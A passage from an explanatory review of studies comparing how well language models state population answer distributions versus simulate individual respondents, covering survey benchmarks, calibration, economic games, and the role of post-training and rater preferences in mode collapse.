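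For the last column, the researchers chose the temperature that brought the token probabilities closest to the survey results, separately for each dataset and type of prompt. Choosing the temperature this way requires the true answers, so GPT-4's 0.273 is a best case that a user without survey data can't count on. A temperature can flatten a distribution but can't change the order of the answers. The fall from 0.550 to 0.273, well below the uniform guess, therefore means that GPT-4's token probabilities contained real information and were mainly too concentrated.

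Llama 3's 0.469 is odd because a high enough temperature turns any set of positive probabilities into the uniform guess, which scores 0.363. Either the search stopped at too low a temperature or some options had a recorded probability of zero, which no temperature can raise.

Meister and colleagues define the knowledge-to-simulation gap as the proportional increase in error from stating to writing a batch:

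$$\mathrm{KS} = \frac{\mathrm{TV}_{\text{batch}}}{\mathrm{TV}_{\text{stated}}} - 1$$

The gap is 21% for GPT-4 (0.278/0.229 − 1) and ranges from 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% for Opus. GPT-4's gap would be 140% if token probabilities were used instead of the batch, so the result depends heavily on the kind of sampling used.

Because the gap is a ratio, it also looks smaller when a model's stated distributions are poor. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the smallest gap and the worst stated distributions. A batch of 30 letters also contains the sampling noise described earlier (0.115 for perfect draws from these surveys). Suppose GPT-4 drew 30 perfect samples from its own stated distribution. If the noise and the model's error are independent, their squares roughly add, and GPT-4's error would rise from 0.229 to about 0.26. That would be a gap of 12% even though the model sampled perfectly. By the same estimate,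 noise accounts for nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap but only about a quarter of Opus's. So the gap is real for some of these models, but the published percentages overstate it.

The benchmark also has a human baseline, for which crowd workers estimated the percentages for the American surveys and the books under the same conditions as the models. Their average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated distributions and about 0.30 for a uniform guess. Meister and colleagues point out that this is a weak baseline, since people are known to misjudge what their political opponents think and nobody would replace a survey with such guesses. In their data, though, people were not significantly better at estimating their own group than the opposite one.

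### Naming the group, showing examples and changing the language

On OpinionQA, naming the group cut the error of GPT-4's stated distributions from 0.400 to 0.181. Without a named group, GPT-4 did slightly worse than a uniform guess (0.381), perhaps because it was unclear whose answers the model should describe. Adding five examples barely changed GPT-4's error (0.179) but cut Opus's from 0.238 to 0.146.

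For books, naming the group increased GPT-4's error from 0.230 to 0.248 and Opus's from 0.210 to 0.285. The models seem to have applied a stereotype of Democrats as keen readers. On average, the five models gave simulated Democrats a 13% chance of being "very unlikely" to read a given book and a 25% chance of being "very likely" to, while 33% and 12% of real Democrats chose those answers. Crowd workers made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Giving the models five examples of real answers largely corrected the mistake and brought the error of both GPT-4 and Opus down to about 0.21.

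Kambhatla and colleagues found hardly any benefit from naming a group. Telling models to imagine being a member of it raised the average score of stated distributions from 80.1 to 81.1, where 100 is a perfect match. Their questions came from every category of each survey, whereas the OpinionQA questions in the earlier benchmark came from a set chosen because groups disagree about them, and a group's name is most informative on such questions. The earlier benchmark also asked for an answer from a group, rather than telling the model to be one person.

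The language of the prompt also affects how closely stated distributions match survey results. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked eight models for stated distributions on 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and territories. Their score is one minus the Wasserstein distance between the stated and surveyed distributions, rescaled to a maximum of 1. For Chinese respondents, GPT-4 scored 0.815 when the prompt was in English and named no country, 0.825 when it named China, 0.863 when it added Chinese survey results, and 0.896 when the whole prompt was also in Chinese. GPT-5 gained far more from the country's name alone, rising from 0.835 to 0.895, and reached 0.904 with all three changes. Across ten countries, using the survey's own language improved the score in over 82% of 240 comparisons.

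Liu and colleagues also report that the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, were closest to opinion in countries such as the United States (0.897) and furthest from opinion in Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). The prompts named no country, so these scores measure how closely the model's default answers resemble opinion in each country. A low score for Egypt doesn't mean the model would misstate Egyptian opinion if asked about Egypt.

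### Stated, repeated and paraphrased answers

Few users would sample by asking for 30 letters in a row. Asking for one answer several times is more natural, and Kambhatla and colleagues compared this method with asking for the whole distribution. They took 92 questions from the Wellcome Global Monitor (a global survey on science and health), OpinionQA and the World Values Survey. For each question, they asked models to state a distribution, to answer the same prompt five times, and to answer five paraphrases of it once each. The table shows the average scores of the five main models when the prompt named no group.

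| Survey | Stated | Same prompt, five answers | Five paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Global Monitor | 82.3 | 65.1 | 62.8 |
| OpinionQA | 83.5 | 72.5 | 75.2 |
| World Values Survey | 74.6 | 54.3 | 54.4 |

Paraphrasing makes little difference on average, so the low scores of repeated answers don't come from a single wording. Part of the deficit comes from the small number of draws. The score, like the one for the 66 countries, is based on rescaled Wasserstein distance. On the invented four-option question from the first section (a 40/30/20/10 split), a perfect sampler with only five draws would average about 85. The researchers also sampled at temperature 0.7, which concentrates the answers further. But a score in the sixties is well below what five draws from the true distribution would give. On the same question, putting everything on the most popular answer scores 67.

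A uniform guess on that question scores 83, so an average score of around 80 for stated distributions is less impressive than it looks. The same paper's calibration experiment gives a way to check this on real data. Kambhatla and colleagues trained a regression to convert each percentage from a model into the real percentage, then rescaled the results to add up to 100 and tested them on new questions. If a model regularly gives 60% to answers that 45% of people choose, the regression learns to lower its 60% estimates. This improved the match in about 95% of settings, by 16 points on average, and one to ten known survey distributions were often enough to train it. After calibration, the two methods scored nearly the same. Averaged over the three surveys, repeated answers rose from 64.0 to 84.6 and stated distributions from 80.1 to 85.1.

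On the World Values Survey, however, the calibrated scores are suspiciously similar. Claude 3.5 scores 80.3 with all three methods, and the calibrated stated distributions of Claude 3.5, Llama 3.2 and Mistral Large have identical scores for every demographic group. Different inputs should produce identical scores only if the regression predicts the same percentage for every option regardless of the input, which is a uniform guess after rescaling. If so, a uniform guess scores 80.3 on these questions and beats the original stated distributions of four of the five main models, which scored between 64.6 and 75.2. The fifth and smallest model, OLMo-2-7B, scored 86.6.

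So on this survey, much of calibration's effect on the larger models was probably to flatten overconfident answers. Stated distributions still scored better than sampled ones, but because they were less concentrated, and for most of these models they did no better than an even split. On other data, a flat answer can also score well by accident. The result isn't general, since on OpinionQA, Claude 3.5's stated distributions scored 91.7 both before and after calibration.

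### Games and personality tests

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a wider range of behaviour. It scores distributions on nine tasks. Three are about moves in economic games, such as how much money a player gives to a stranger, three are about answers to a 50-item personality questionnaire, and three involve inferring a personality score or an age.

The researchers obtained each distribution in two ways. They simulated it by asking for one person's move, answer or trait at a time and pooling the replies, and they got a stated version by asking a single question about the population. The table gives Wasserstein distances for four of the tasks, with the simulated distance before the slash and the stated distance after it. The units differ between rows. The noise floor again comes from resampling the human data.

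| Task | Noise floor | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3-4B | Centaur-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move in a game | 2.0 | 21.3 / 5.4 | 26.7 / 8.9 | 26.9 / 12.2 | 16.9 / 32.3 |
| Questionnaire answer, from demographics | 0.26 | 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.73 / 0.36 | 1.14 / 0.58 | 0.43 / 0.78 |
| Personality score, from demographics | 0.65 | 4.4 / 2.1 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 5.1 / 9.7 | 3.2 / 5.2 |
| Age, from personality | 0.42 | 1.7 / 1.9 | 3.7 / 5.9 | 10.4 / 12.3 | 5.2 / 15.7 |

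The first row is the cleanest comparison because every simulated player got the same prompt, which contained only the rules of the game. All 13 general-purpose models tested both ways were more accurate when they stated the distribution than when they simulated players, usually with less than half the error. Their simulated moves varied too little. In the game of giving money to a stranger, 11 of the benchmark's 20 models were exactly the same distance from the human data, 25.8 on a 100-point scale, as would happen if they all gave the same answer nearly every time.

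In the other tasks, the simulation prompt described a particular person, so a narrow distribution is partly a result of guessing well. Age is hard to predict from personality, so the most accurate single guess for almost anyone is near the middle of the age range. Pooling these guesses gives far too few young and old people, even if each guess is the best available. Claude Opus 5 made the most accurate individual predictions of any model, yet the spread of its simulated answers averaged 53% of the human spread over the nine tasks. Some of the advantage of stated distributions in these tasks therefore comes from the difference between the questions and is not evidence about the ability to sample.

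Guessing ages is also the task where stating the distribution most often gives worse results. It did so for 11 of the 13 general-purpose models. Huang and colleagues don't explain this, but half the people who took the online personality test were 22 or younger, and a model that answered as if they were typical of all adults would put far too much weight on older ages.

Centaur-70B shows the opposite pattern, doing worse with stated distributions than with simulated ones on all nine tasks. It ranks second of all models on simulated distributions and last on stated ones. Its developers fine-tuned it on records of individual choices in psychology experiments, which evidently taught it to vary its answers as people do. Its simulated answers had 93% of the spread of human answers. The fine-tuning may also have damaged its ability to follow unfamiliar instructions, which could explain its very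 poor stated distributions. It answered only 38% of multiple-choice economics questions correctly, half as many as GPT-4.1.

Huang and colleagues tested three other models with behavioural training both ways, and the results were less clear. Two did better by stating the distribution on four of the nine tasks, and the third did so on six. The researchers conclude that such models tend to simulate better than they state, but these results strongly support that only for Centaur.

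The two methods ranked models in moderately similar orders (correlation 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement). Models that are better than others at stating a population's distribution of answers also tend to be better at simulating it, although their simulated distributions are much worse than their stated ones.

### Predicting an experiment's effect and simulating it

Researchers often simulate people to find out what a change would do, such as whether a penalty makes a group cooperate more. They then want to know the direction of an effect, which is simpler than a full distribution. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gap between describing and simulating also appears in this simpler case.

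They built 30 tasks from classic social science experiments. To test judgment, they described the situation and the intervention, and asked the model which way the outcome would move. To test simulation, they had the model play all the participants, who acted over several rounds and saw only what a real participant would see. They ran each experiment with and without the intervention, compared the average outcomes, and repeated this with five sampled populations. Each result either agreed with the human study, went the opposite way or showed no difference:

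$$\text{net score} = \frac{\text{agreeing} - \text{opposite}}{\text{all results}}$$

A score of 1 means every direction was right, and random guessing scores about 0. GLM-5.3 was the best of eight models at both tasks. When judging, it averaged 27.6 right and 2.2 opposite out of 30, a net score of 0.847. When simulating, it averaged 19.8 right and 6.2 opposite, a net score of 0.453. All eight models scored higher when judging than when simulating, by 0.37 to 0.51.

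The name "bias cascade" refers to the proposed cause, that small differences between simulated and real behaviour build up as participants react to one another. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a model holds exactly the same beliefs as people. An intervention raises from 1/4 to 3/4 the chance that a participant thinks cooperation is worthwhile. People cooperate only when they think it is worthwhile, so their cooperation rate also rises from 1/4 to 3/4. The model, trained to be helpful, always cooperates, so its simulation shows no effect.

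The results partly fit this account. Simulations were less accurate for experiments with more steps between the intervention and the outcome. The gap between judgment and simulation was largest for experiments on networks and communication (0.596 against 0.011) and almost absent in social psychology (0.521 against 0.508). With only 30 tasks, though, the experiments with more steps may also differ from the others in other ways.

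Telling the model its own prediction before the simulation barely helped. GLM-5.3's score rose from 0.453 to 0.520, a difference that could be due to chance. Doubling the number of participants also barely helped, so neither a missing prediction nor a small population seems to explain the gap. Rewording the instruction that assigns the roles had a larger effect, with scores ranging from 0.220 to 0.593 across paraphrases. That range is nearly as wide as the gap, so a single score for how well a model simulates means little without the prompt.

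The judgment scores may also reflect memorisation, because the experiments are classics whose results appear in textbooks that were probably in the models' training data. Recalling a published result would not help a model predict the result of a new experiment. The study shows that a model can fail to act out an effect that it predicts correctly, but the size of the gap between prediction and behaviour could be quite different for interventions nobody has tried.

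### Where stating fails

Small models often can't produce a usable list of percentages, so Meister and colleagues left several out of their ranking. Llama-3-8B followed the format in 40% of its attempts and Llama-2-7B in 52%, while two small DeepSeek models made for programming almost never did. Size wasn't the only factor, and batches could be even harder. Llama-2-70B followed the format for 97% of the stated distributions but only 3% of the batches.

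A small model may also write valid percentages that are wrong. On OpinionQA, OLMo-2-7B was the one model that scored lower when it stated a distribution (65.4) than when it answered repeatedly (72.3). When Kambhatla and colleagues let it reason in writing first, its score for stated distributions rose to 85.2. The model had what it needed but couldn't use it in an immediate answer. Qwen3-4B had the same weakness on the benchmark from two years later, where stating a distribution gave worse results on four of nine tasks.

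Reasoning does not always help. It lowered Claude 3.5's score on OpinionQA from 91.9 to 80.3 when the prompt named a group. The model's reasoning would include a true generalization, such as that men report more confidence in their scientific knowledge than women, and its percentages would then exaggerate the difference.

Models seem to have lacked knowledge most clearly about book preferences. When the prompt only named the group, the uniform guess had a lower error (0.223) than every model and output method in Meister and colleagues' comparison. Even with five examples, the best stated distributions had an error of 0.207, less than two percentage points better than the uniform guess. People's politics and sex are less obvious guides to their taste in books than to their political opinions, and the models' training data presumably included few surveys of book preferences.

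But the target here is noisy, because only about 18 people from each group rated each book. By the formula in the first section, a sample of that size typically differs from the group's true distribution by about 0.16 on a four-point scale. Even someone who knew exactly how likely American Democrats are to read each book would have an error of about 0.16, and the uniform guess's error is only 0.06 higher. At best, the models closed about a quarter of that gap. The data show that naming a group can mislead a model about books, but with such a small gap they can provide little evidence that a model describes readers well.

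## Why a model can state a distribution it does not sample

To state a distribution, a model only has to produce one correct reply. If that reply is "A 70%, B 30%", the ideal output distribution puts all its probability on it. To sample from the same distribution, the model has to give the reply "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" a probability of 0.3. A collapsed model, which concentrates its probability on a single reply, can therefore state a distribution accurately but sample from it badly.

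The software that draws the tokens supplies the randomness, so the network only has to score A 0.85 higher than B. GPT-4o's scores are far from that gap, and most of the evidence about the cause concerns what developers do after pretraining.

### Ten prompts for five targets

Jang and colleagues tried to fix GPT-4o's sampling by rewording the request. They used five target distributions: an even choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, and two uneven choices among five options (40/10/0/10/40 and 50/20/10/10/10). Eight of the ten prompts asked for one answer per call, with 200 calls per target. The other two asked for the whole distribution in one reply.

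| What the prompt did | Average TV |
|---|---|
| Asked for one answer, with no correction | 0.52 |
| Reported how the model had answered so far | 0.47 |
| Apologised for unclear earlier instructions | 0.48 |
| Described the bias as that of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Warned about mode collapse by name | 0.52 |
| Showed 20 examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Asked for silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
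| Gave a sampling algorithm to work through | 0.48 |
| Asked for a list of 20 answers | 0.03 |
| Asked for percentages | 0.03 |

With the plain request, GPT-4o's errors on the three uneven targets were 0.30, 0.60 and 0.50, the same errors a model would make by always giving the most probable answer. The corrections mostly left these errors unchanged or lowered the error on one target while raising it on another. For example, naming mode collapse cut the error on the 70/30 choice from 0.30 to 0.125 but raised it from 0.60 to 0.78 on the 40/10/0/10/40 target.

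The sampling algorithm required GPT-4o to make up a number between 0 and 1, then pick the option whose range contained it. For the 70/30 choice, all its numbers fell between 0.23 and 0.65. Every number below 0.7 means A, so the model answered A all 200 times while applying the rule correctly. On the 50/20/10/10/10 target, it also usually failed to follow the rule, giving the answer that matched its number in only 20% of replies.

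The 0.03 for percentages overstates GPT-4o's error because it includes sampling noise. To score the percentages like the other answers, Jang and colleagues used software to draw 200 samples from the stated distribution. Sampling noise alone would give even a perfectly stated distribution a score of about 0.04 on these targets.

The lists succeeded because the model composed them instead of drawing each answer independently. GPT-4o wrote ten lists of 20 answers for each target, and the answers came in nearly the same order each time. For the even choice, the lists' error was 0.000, whereas 200 independent draws would typically miss by 0.056. When Jang and colleagues shortened the list to one answer, the errors rose back to between 0.30 and 0.60. A list of 20 is thus closer to a stated distribution than to 20 draws.

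Since all five targets were in the prompt, these successes show only that GPT-4o had understood the request that it failed to carry out.

Five other models also matched the target better in lists than in single answers, to varying degrees. Lists of 20 were within 0.05 of the target in all 25 combinations of model and target, while single answers missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's single answers were about as collapsed as GPT-4o's, with an average error of 0.47. GPT-5.4's average error was 0.29, and its most common answer when picking a number from 1 to 100 (73) made up only 11% of its answers.

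### The temperature that would give 70/30

Score gaps come in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and a gap of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With the 70/30 prompt, GPT-4o's gap between A and B was 14.75 nats. At temperature 1 that makes B about one answer in 2.5 million. Temperature divides the gap, and a 70/30 split needs a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$, so for a gap $g$ the required temperature is

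$$T = \frac{g}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} = \frac{g}{0.847}$$

Matching the target ratio would require a temperature of 16.5 for a gap of 14 nats, and 17.4 for the measured gap of 14.75. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. At that setting, B would still be only about one answer in 1,600. No single temperature would suit every target, either. For a 40/30/15/10/5 choice, the gap between the top two answers was over 16 nats and their target ratio is 4 to 3, so the temperature would have to be above 55.

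Mentioning the distribution made GPT-4o more certain. Without the 70/30 instruction, its gap was 6.5 nats. When Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages, all 200 answers changed from A to B. GPT-4o evidently used the percentages to pick the more probable answer, as if it had been asked to predict a single outcome rather than sample from the distribution.

### Before and after post-training

Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the same five targets. The table shows the average TV for single answers.

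| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

All three base models missed both uneven five-option targets by 0.30 or more. Tuning usually increased the error. The one clear exception was the 70/30 choice, where Llama's error fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

For OLMo-2, a model whose developers published every stage of training, the average error rose each time:

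- The base model's error was 0.236.
- It was 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies.
- It was 0.411 after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of replies to favour the one that raters preferred.
- It was 0.442 after reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check.

More training doesn't have this effect by itself. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model after further pretraining on trillions of tokens, with no instruction tuning. Its error was 0.168, slightly below the original base model's 0.203.

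One weakness in the comparison of base and tuned models is that they received different prompts. Base models don't reliably follow bare instructions, so Jang and colleagues showed them three worked examples, while the tuned models got the question in their usual chat format. Another experiment removes this difference. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and tuning changes them. The researchers took the difference between the tuned and base weights and added a fraction $\alpha$ of it to the base model:

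$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

They used the same example-based prompt throughout, so only the weights varied.

| Fraction of the update, α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, supervised tuning | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, full instruction tuning | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

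The error and the probability of the top answer both grow gradually with the size of the update. For Qwen2.5, that probability rose from 0.59 in the base model to 0.85 with the full update. The values at 1.25 times the full update are weaker evidence, because moving the weights past those of the trained model can damage it in other ways. The change in weights raised Qwen2.5's error by 0.26, about three quarters of the 0.34 increase in the original comparison. The chat format and the missing examples probably account for the rest.

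These base models have at most eight billion parameters, since developers of the largest systems rarely release a base version. Each OLMo-2 stage also builds on the previous ones, so the results show how much error a stage added after the earlier stages, not what that stage would do alone.

### Simulated people against a described population

The same split appears on survey questions, where the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Jang and colleagues wrote 100 personas, short descriptions of people that gave race, sex, age, education, income and party in combinations found among Pew's respondents. GPT-4o answered 100 Pew questions once as each persona. The pooled answers had an average TV of 0.46 from the real results, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4o stated the population's percentages without personas.

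To test whether the choice of personas caused the error, the researchers drew new personas for each question from the people who had answered it. The error was 0.48, not significantly different from the error with the original personas. The answers varied too little within each persona. In 50 repeated calls, 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question gave the same answer every time. A persona's six attributes fit many people who disagree with one another, so a faithful simulation would vary its answers, even though a single real person might not.

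Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's stated percentages were worst, they were more accurate than the pooled personas (an error of 0.34 against 0.49). This suggests that the advantage of stating doesn't depend on GPT-4o knowing the populations well. The result is more convincing because choosing those questions favours the personas.

Researchers who need individual answers can't use a single set of percentages, so Jang and colleagues varied the prompt. For each persona, they randomly chose the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the description. This reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls. On a smaller set of questions, changing the spacing, punctuation and opening words gave only 13% of the improvement, so most of it depends on changing the order or wording.

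The variation could come from the model's representation of public opinion, or the new prompts could simply make its answers more random. To test this, Jang and colleagues compared the pooled answers of two smaller models with the distributions those models stated. For Qwen3-8B, varying the prompt reduced the distance between the pooled answers and the stated distribution from 0.507 to 0.291, while the pooled answers were 0.360 from a uniform distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B, the distance to the stated distribution fell from 0.556 to 0.375, and the distance to uniform was 0.448. They conclude that the answers moved towards the stated distribution rather than a uniform one.

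But random answers can produce the same pattern. Suppose every persona picks the first of five options, while the model states 40/30/20/10/0. The pooled answers are 0.60 from the stated distribution. Replacing half of them with random picks gives 60/10/10/10/10, which is 0.30 from the stated distribution and 0.40 from uniform. The answers are now closer to the stated distribution than to uniform, although the change used no knowledge. Averaging over option orders can also flatten answers, as the census experiments showed.

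Party differences are a better test of whether varied prompts reveal real structure, because random scatter would blur them. With varied prompts, the gap between GPT-4o's simulated Democrats and Republicans correlated more strongly with the real gap (0.68, up from 0.57) and had the right direction on 76% of questions, up from 64%. This favours real structure, but only 25 questions had enough data, so the improvement in direction amounts to three questions. Jang and colleagues leave open why reordering the options changes an answer that is otherwise almost fixed.

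### Base models as respondents, assistants as forecasters

Grief-Albert and colleagues use "emulation" to mean pooling simulated interviews and "estimation" to mean asking for percentages. The table extends the Qwen3-14B comparison from the first section to all their model pairs. Each figure is the TV averaged over the whole population and six groups.

| Model | Interviews, base | Interviews, post-trained | Percentages, base | Percentages, post-trained |
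|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | | 0.142 |
| Uniform guess | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.271 |

Before post-training, interviewing the models and asking them for percentages were about equally accurate. Afterwards the interviews were much worse and the percentages only modestly better, so much of the models' knowledge of public opinion must come from pretraining. The 7B pair is an exception only for some groups. When no group was named, its error fell from 0.235 to 0.175, but for very conservative people it rose from 0.268 to 0.370. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, with about half the error of a uniform guess, but its base model isn't public, so we can't tell what post-training contributed.

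The interview setup encouraged varied replies from the post-trained models. Grief-Albert and colleagues ran them at temperature 1.5 and, when the prompt named no group, asked for the full range of American opinion. Even so, the post-trained models' replies to a question shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word phrases with one another as the base models' replies did. The post-trained models also exaggerated group differences to about twice their real size, whereas the base models shrank them to about 70% of it.

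Hu and colleagues found that the effect of post-training on SimBench depends on how much people disagree. They measured disagreement by entropy, scaled so that 0 means everyone gave the same answer and 1 means an even split. Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which for two options is a split of roughly 76/24. Above that, the base models did better. The correlation between entropy and benefit was −0.94 for averages over groups of questions, but individual questions vary far more.

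Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. In their statistical analysis, instruction tuning added 6.5 points directly, probably through better instruction-following, and subtracted 1.7 points by making the answers more concentrated. The analysis, which they call causal, can't separate the effect of tuning from that of the difference in method described in the first section. The token probabilities used for base models are often close to uniform on survey questions, and a near-uniform answer scores well when people are evenly split and badly when they agree. Some of the trade-off may therefore come from the way Hu and colleagues questioned the base models. The results do show that stated distributions are also too concentrated, though much less so than sampled ones.

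### What happens if raters prefer typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace collapse to the people who rate replies. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters favour such text even when it is no better, training on their preferences will favour it as well. Zhang and colleagues measure how typical a reply is by its log-probability under the base model, and write the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$ as

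$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + r_{\text{true}}(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reply's real quality, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's distribution, and $\alpha$ now stands for the strength of the raters' bias. (The full formula has a further term that is the same for every reply and cancels out.) Training looks for the distribution $\pi$ with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

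$$\max_\pi\; \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum has a known form, in which each reply's base probability grows exponentially with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Putting the biased reward into this formula turns the typicality term into $\exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$, which is $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. Multiplying by the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already there gives

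$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

When several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so the optimum keeps their base proportions if there is no bias. Any bias raises the exponent above 1, which shifts probability from the other replies to the most typical one, as lowering the temperature would.

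For example, three equally good jokes might have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing them by their sum, 0.38, gives the second row of the table. The last row uses $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Exponent | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
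| 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 6.7 | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |

The same arithmetic can improve stated distributions. Suppose the three replies are different sets of percentages for a survey question, and the most probable set is correct. Sharpening then raises the chance of a correct statement from 50% to 96.6%. If the most probable set is wrong, sharpening makes the model repeat the error more often. Zhang and colleagues use a similar argument to justify asking a collapsed model for several answers with a probability for each. The model still gives its most probable reply, but that reply is now a distribution.

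As evidence of the bias, they took 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had scored as equally correct and found that the more typical reply tended to get a higher helpfulness score. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. In four other datasets, the preferred reply was the more typical one in 52% to 62% of pairs. However, equally correct replies can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful, so some of the apparent bias could be good judgment by the raters.

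How much collapse the bias causes is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, which is that average times the number of tokens. For replies of $n$ tokens, their estimate implies an exponent of $1+\alpha/(n\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 tokens, the exponent is 1.06 instead of 6.7, and the three jokes would have probabilities of about 51%, 30% and 19%. The data support a preference for typical text, but they don't show that the preference is strong enough to produce the collapse seen in practice.

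### Collapse without preference data

Raters' preferences are probably not the only cause of collapse, since supervised training on example replies seems to cause it too. Mistral-7B's developers describe its tuning as supervised, with no reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet its error in Jang and colleagues' test more than doubled after tuning. In Zhang and colleagues' own measurements of poems from the Tulu-3 models, the diversity score (the average difference in meaning between replies) fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised tuning and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss came before any preference training.

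Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the Olmo 3 models through every stage of post-training. They generated 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect on diversity, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Version | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
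|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning model) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (direct answers) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | | | −7 | 93% |

The Think model learned from reasoning written by just two other models, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's supervised tuning started from the already collapsed Think model and restored some of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine where the collapse happens. Switching off the Think model's reasoning didn't restore variety, so the format of its replies doesn't explain the loss. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, which were more common in the base model's replies. On one set of programming tasks, only 38% of the drop remained when the researchers compared correct answers alone.

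These results rule out preference training as the sole cause, but they don't rule out typicality bias altogether. The two models that wrote Think's examples had themselves been post-trained, so their text may already have been unusually typical, and a student model can learn that narrowness by copying it.

Supervised tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's range of answers. It trains the model to give the example replies high probability, so if 70% of the examples for a prompt say A and 30% say B, the model does best by giving A 70% of the time and B 30%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested this by tuning four instruction-tuned models on real people's survey answers and measuring how often two independent answers to the same question match. If people split 70/30, two of their answers match with probability 0.58 ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$).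 A fully collapsed model's answers always match, which gives a ratio of 1.7 between the model's match rate and the human one. Before tuning, this ratio was typically between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the four models. With enough survey data, it came close to 1 for all four. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers, and tuning reduced their variety towards the human level.

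A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee the right distribution, because two answers drawn from a 30/70 split match as often as two drawn from a 70/30 split. The experiment shows that supervised tuning can undo overconcentration when the examples are as varied as the target. Ordinary instruction data usually contain one good reply per prompt, so a model that fits them well tends to concentrate on one good reply.

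### One character or a sharper distribution

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a theory called the persona selection model. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by all kinds of people. Post-training then steers it towards one character, the helpful assistant. When a researcher asks for a Republican's opinion, a base model can continue the text as any of the Republicans it has learned to imitate, but a post-trained model may produce the assistant's impression of a Republican, which is much the same each time. When the researcher asks for percentages, the assistant gives an informed estimate, which is a task it is good at.

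This would explain the exaggerated group differences, since impressions tend towards stereotype. But Grief-Albert and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training concentrates outputs without the model playing any character. Concentration alone can exaggerate group differences. If a base model has Democrats choosing an answer 60% of the time and Republicans 40%, squaring and rescaling the probabilities gives 69% and 31%, which widens the gap from 20 points to 38.

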